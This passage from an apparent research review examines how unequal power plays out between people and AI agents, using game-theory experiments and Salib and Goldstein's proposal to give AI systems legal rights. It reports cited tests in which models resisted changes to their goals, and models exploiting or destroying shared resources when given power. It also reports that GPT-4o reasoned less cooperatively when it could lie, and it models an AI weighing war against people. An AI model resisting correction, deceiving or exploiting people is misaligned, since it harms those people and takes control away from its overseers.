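Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with sanctions would not solve the problem, because an AI that expects its owner to shut it down anyway has little to lose by misbehaving. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, because it benefits one side at the other's expense and people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable.

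Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. People and AI systems could then make many small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a medical discovery, and a side that attacked would lose its future gains from trade. This would turn the game into a "stag hunt", in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to. Mutual attack would remain an equilibrium, so each side would still need a reason to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein think the law could provide one by signalling people's intention to cooperate.

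One objection to giving AI systems property rights is that property would make them more powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that would probably win a war should attack only if it expects to gain more than it would by continuing to trade. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could then expect 40% from fighting, which leaves 20% to bargain over. Salib and Goldstein also suggest withdrawing the rights from systems that use their wealth to become more dangerous.

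In the same calculation, an AI with a 90% chance of winning could expect 72% from a war and people 8%. That would still leave 20% to bargain over, but people might have to accept little more than 8%. Peace can therefore still be better for both sides when power is very unequal, though they may not get equal shares. Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument for peace fails once an AI could win with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade.

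Their proposal also assumes that an AI will act on the long-term value of cooperation. The king games give some reason to doubt that a model will do so, even when it can identify the profitable strategy. All six models in the table correctly chose a sustainable strategy over immediate gain in at least 92% of test questions, yet most of them destroyed the pool when one agent was king. More capable systems may do better, and the games did not include contracts or trade.

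*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that discusses the model, says that researchers have done almost no formal game theory on interactions between people and human-level AI.

### Whether results about people apply to AI agents

Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2026 study by Kasberger and colleagues, who found that changing the probability that the game continues and the reward for cooperating affected simple learning algorithms in much the same way as people. However, the algorithms used different strategies and cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky.

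Other researchers are more sceptical. Borah cites SimBench, which compares language models with 20 datasets on human behaviour and found that even the best models matched people only modestly. Anwar and Georgalos describe an emerging consensus that researchers must study people and machines together, because they cannot tell how a mixed group will behave by studying either alone. Whether the laboratory results on unequal power carry over depends on several conditions, and on which side is stronger.

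### Small and fixed differences in power

In the London experiments, strong players could impose only modestly larger fines than weak players, and the gap never changed. The gap in power between a person and an AI agent can be much larger. As Salib and Goldstein point out, an AI's owner may legally copy, restrict, modify or delete it, while the AI has no legal rights. No player in the experiments could modify another. Strong players had to give weak players a reason to cooperate, but an owner can retrain an AI agent to behave differently. A customer who can only stop using an AI agent has far less power than an owner, and is closer to a player with an outside option.

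An AI agent that sets prices or approves refunds may have limited power over a person, much like a player in a power-to-take game. But its power could grow with new abilities or responsibilities. The experiments on preventive war, in which binding promises by the rising side reduced fighting, are a better guide to that situation than games with fixed ratios.

### An experimenter who enforces the rules

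In laboratory games, the rules limit how much a punisher can deduct, and no player can remove another unless the design allows it. But it is normal for a person who owns an AI agent to remove it, as software companies do when they replace old versions of their products. The closest human experiment is therefore the one in Kiel and Hamburg, where the player who could replace partners often used this power to take more.

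The comparison works only if the AI agent has something to lose, as the single players did. Replacement would not threaten an AI agent without long-term goals, but an agent with such goals might have a reason to avoid it. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals.

When the AI agent is stronger, the company that runs it and the law must enforce the limits on its power, as the experimenter does in an experiment. Results about limited power are useful only while the company and the law can keep the agent within those limits. Experiments with fixed rules cannot show what happens if the agent escapes them.

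### Anger and costly resistance

Weak players had leverage when they were willing to lose money to hurt the strong player and the strong player minded being hurt. In the power-to-take games, irritation and contempt accompanied this resistance. An AI agent does not need to feel anything to resist, since GPT-5.2 could make exploitation unprofitable by continuing to defect. But the agents in the public-goods game with fines did not retaliate. A person with power over an AI agent may therefore meet firm resistance or none, depending on the model and the responses available to it.

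Results on computer-drawn offers in the ultimatum game and on the extortion program in Zhejiang suggest that people may also resist a powerful AI agent less than they would resist a person. Makovi and colleagues expected people to resent punishment less when they think it comes from a machine, because people do not see machines as having emotions or intentions. This could make punishment by an AI agent more effective, but also make exploitation easier.

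Even angry people have little leverage over an AI agent if losing their business or labour doesn't affect its decisions. Refusing to buy or work can still hurt the results of an agent instructed to maximise income, but one person's refusal may change nothing if the agent has many other customers or workers, or if its instructions ignore such losses.

### Restraint out of fairness

Many strong players, such as the red players in Jena, took less than they could. People may show less of this restraint towards AI agents, because those who feel no guilt about exploiting a machine have less reason to hold back. The results from Japan suggest that this is not universal. People who could chat with GPT-5.2 also cooperated with it as much as with a person. But GPT-5.2 was an equal partner that could defect in return, so the experiment does not show how people would treat an AI agent that could not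 respond.

AI agents can also show restraint, as GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash did when they played the king. In the runs that Borah describes in detail, however, GPT-4o and o3 took little as king until the last round and then took a large share, which looks more like concern about future rounds than about fairness. The ability to lie also changed the models' written reasoning. GPT-4o's reasoning as king was cooperative in 90% of cases when it could not lie, but in only 50% when it could.

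Copies of one model are also likely to behave more alike than people do. Anwar and Georgalos cite studies in which language models used a narrower range of strategies than humans. In a human experiment, some strong players are fair and others exploit their partners, so the average is informative. If one model held power over thousands of people, most of them might get the same treatment, good or bad.

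### Random roles, short games and low stakes

Laboratory players usually know that chance gave them their role and that it will last only an hour or two. An AI's owner has a lasting legal claim to it and may feel more entitled to use their power. Permanent punishers in Bonn abused their role more over time, so short experiments may understate the problem. When an AI agent is the powerful party, someone, usually a company, has decided to give it that role. The field experiments in Uganda and Ethiopia suggest that people accept power more readily when they have had a say in who holds it, but those experiments involved human leaders.

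Low stakes limit the evidence from both people and AI agents. In the game with supposed machines, 20 tokens were worth ten cents. For language models, the "dollars" in a king game are numbers in a text, and losing them does not reduce what an agent can buy afterwards. The imaginary money in the trucking game had a similar weakness. An AI agent with real resources and lasting goals could behave differently from one that earns points for 12 rounds. People would also have more at stake if the AI agent controlled their job or income. A large loss might make them more willing to resist, as very high claims did in Chengdu, or deter them from resisting, as the risk of replacement did in Kiel and Hamburg.
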